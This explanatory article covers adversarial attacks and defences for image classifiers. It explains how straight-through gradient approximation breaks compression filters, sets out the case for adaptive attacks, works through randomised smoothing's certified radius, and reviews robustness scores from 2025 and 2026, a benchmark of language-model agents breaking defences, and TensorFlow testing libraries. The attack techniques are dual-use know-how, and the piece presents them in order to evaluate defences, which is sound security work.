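An attacker who knows about the filter faces one obstacle. Write $g(x)$ for the filtered picture and $f$ for the network. Compression includes rounding, and the slope of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through $g$ returns nothing useful. Athalye and colleagues get round this by using the real filter on the way forwards and ignoring it on the way back. Since a filter is meant to leave the picture looking nearly the same, $g(x)\approx x$, they treat its slope as 1:

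$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(x)}$$

Each step of the attack then has four parts:

1. Compress the current picture.
2. Run the compressed version through the network and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the uncompressed picture.
4. Clip the result to the budget and compress again.

A filter that rounds pixel values to multiples of 8, for example, turns both 98 and 99 into 96. Raising a pixel from 98 to 99 therefore has no effect, and an ordinary gradient attack gets a gradient of zero. The approximate gradient, taken at 96, still indicates that a higher value would help the attack. After three steps of one grey level, the pixel is at 101, which the filter rounds to 104, so the network's input rises by eight grey levels.

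Using this method, and averaging for the randomised filters, Athalye and colleagues defeated all five filters from one ICLR paper: cropping, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, and two that rebuild parts of the picture. On Inception v3, they produced the chosen wrong label every time and reduced accuracy to zero for the strongest filter. They don't name a framework when describing the network. A filter may still stop an attacker who doesn't expect it, but it gives almost no protection against one who does.

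Athalye and colleagues conclude from these cases that any test of a defence must include an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete by someone who knows exactly how it works. They also advise counting a picture as safe only if it survives every attack tried. If two attacks each fool the classifier on half of the pictures, but different halves, reporting either attack alone gives an accuracy of 50%, even though an attacker using both could fool the classifier on every picture.

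In March 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing, which adds a penalty to adversarial training whenever the logits for a clean picture and its altered version differ. They reported that it raised ImageNet accuracy from 1.5% to 27.9% under a white-box iterative attack. In July, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye reduced the accuracy of a network trained this way to 0.6% under the conditions in which its designers had claimed it was robust.

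### A guarantee by adding noise

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. The best-known approach for large images is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. It adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label:

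$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here σ is the strength of the noise. If the winning label's share is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can make another label win. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations.

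Suppose σ is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the network labels 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies "cat". Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is almost certainly at least 90%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of "cat" can fall. Moving the picture by 0.32 can lower the share from 90% to 74% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a move of at least 0.64.

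A radius of 0.64 is twice the average change of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to get any wrong label from an ordinary Inception v3. It is still small against a max-norm attacker. Changing every value in a 299 by 299 picture by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 2.03, so the guarantee covers one-level changes to at most about a tenth of the values.

The guarantee also requires the network to classify thousands of noisy copies of each picture, after first learning to recognise objects through heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues certified a correct label for 49% of ImageNet test pictures at a radius of 0.5. A certificate guarantees only that the label won't change within the radius, so a wrong label can be certified too.

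### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly measure robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks that needs no adjustment for each model. A model gets credit for a picture only if it classifies the picture correctly under every attack. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by this measure.

*Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 networks from that leaderboard at ε = 8. Their listed accuracies under attack range from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best of them has a clean accuracy of 93.25% and was trained with 50 million additional synthetic images, according to a partial copy of the leaderboard in *Initial Query*, a test page on Nicholas Carlini's website. Its 70.69% dates from 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues reported a higher figure, 74%, in 2024. They predicted from the trend that more computation would raise accuracy only slowly, towards a ceiling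 of about 90%.

Much of the progress since 2017 seems to come from larger networks and more data. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) compares add-on defences for a medium-sized network. One defence published in 2026 reaches 48% to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, depending on the training method it is combined with. If the perturbation limit was the usual ε = 8, that is only a few percentage points above the Mądry network.

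For ImageNet the usual budget is smaller. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust models that keep between 26% and 64% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 4. One of the best, a large transformer called MeanSparse Swin-L, has 78.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 62.1% under attack. In 2016 no one had managed to make an ImageNet network resist iterative attacks. Robust models are usually still less accurate on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8, no robust model in *VanillaBench* was more accurate on clean pictures than an ordinary model with the same architecture, and where the match was exact, the robust model was 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate. Some robust models matched or beat the benchmark's ordinary reference model on clean pictures, but only in the CIFAR-10 tests with an L2 budget. The framework used for these networks is unknown.

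Awad and colleagues provide the largest recent set of results that certainly come from TensorFlow. They trained their 36 networks with ε = 2, using free adversarial training, a method that needs less computation. It uses each batch four times in a row, and a single backpropagation pass computes the gradients for both the weights and the pixels. The table shows accuracy on all 50,000 validation images under 20 steps of projected gradient descent.

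| Network | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 58.5% | 43.5% | 30.0% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 68.6% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| ResNet-RS-152 | 67.6% | 53.5% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 72.4% | 54.7% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

None of the 36 networks kept more than 19% accuracy at ε = 4, whereas the Swin-L kept 62% against AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test. The 36 networks had less training and used a less computationally demanding method, which probably explains part of the difference. A change of two grey levels still fools MobileNetV2, a phone-sized network, on 70% of pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures is below 60%. Size alone isn't enough to make a network robust, since the ViT-Large is hardly more robust than MobileNetV2 at ε = 4 despite having 87 times as many weights.

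Adversarial training that uses less computation can also fail abruptly at larger perturbation budgets. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares training methods on a small CIFAR-10 network. With ε = 8, free adversarial training gave 40.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and training with ten attack steps gave 47.0%. With ε = 16, free adversarial training fell to 0%, while the ten-step method still gave 22.3%. Using fewer attack steps can therefore bring back the failure that Kurakin and colleagues encountered in 2016.

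Some defences still mask gradients. Awad and colleagues point to a 2024 paper by Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr on one called "ensemble everything everywhere", which combines a network's answers at several image resolutions. Adaptive attacks and a check for gradient masking, two remedies favoured in the ICLR study six years earlier, again exposed the weakness.

### Can AI agents break published defences?

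Designing an adaptive attack takes expert work, so many defences never get a serious test. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether agents built on large language models can do that work on their own. The agent gets a published defence and must produce adversarial examples that defeat it. The benchmark includes defences written as simple, homework-style exercises as well as the original code from research papers.

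In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the researchers' agent broke 75% of the exercises. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of them but only 37% of the real defences. The gap suggests that understanding and running other people's research code is a large part of the difficulty. Language models have improved a great deal since these 2025 results, so current agents can probably break more. An agent's failure is weak evidence that a defence works, because a human expert might still break it.

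### Tools for TensorFlow users

Developers can use existing libraries of attacks to test a TensorFlow classifier. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which began at IBM, contains attacks and defences for several frameworks, including TensorFlow. It was still getting new releases in 2025, so it is the safest starting point among the older tools. Eykholt and colleagues took their road-sign network from another library, CleverHans, whose last major version came out in 2021. Both libraries can run projected gradient descent and the Carlini–Wagner attack on a trained model.

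*Auto-ART* automates more of the procedure. It screens a model for gradient masking before the main test, for instance by checking whether white-box and black-box results differ by more than a set threshold. It then runs attacks under several norms, because a network trained to resist max-norm changes may be much weaker against changes measured by other norms.

Google's Neural Structured Learning can wrap a Keras model so that each training update also lowers the loss on adversarial examples. Its version 1.4.0 dates from 2022, so a developer should check that it works with the installed version of TensorFlow. By default it crafts each adversarial example with a single gradient step. Anyone who needs protection against iterative attacks has to raise that number and then test the trained network with more steps than were used in training.
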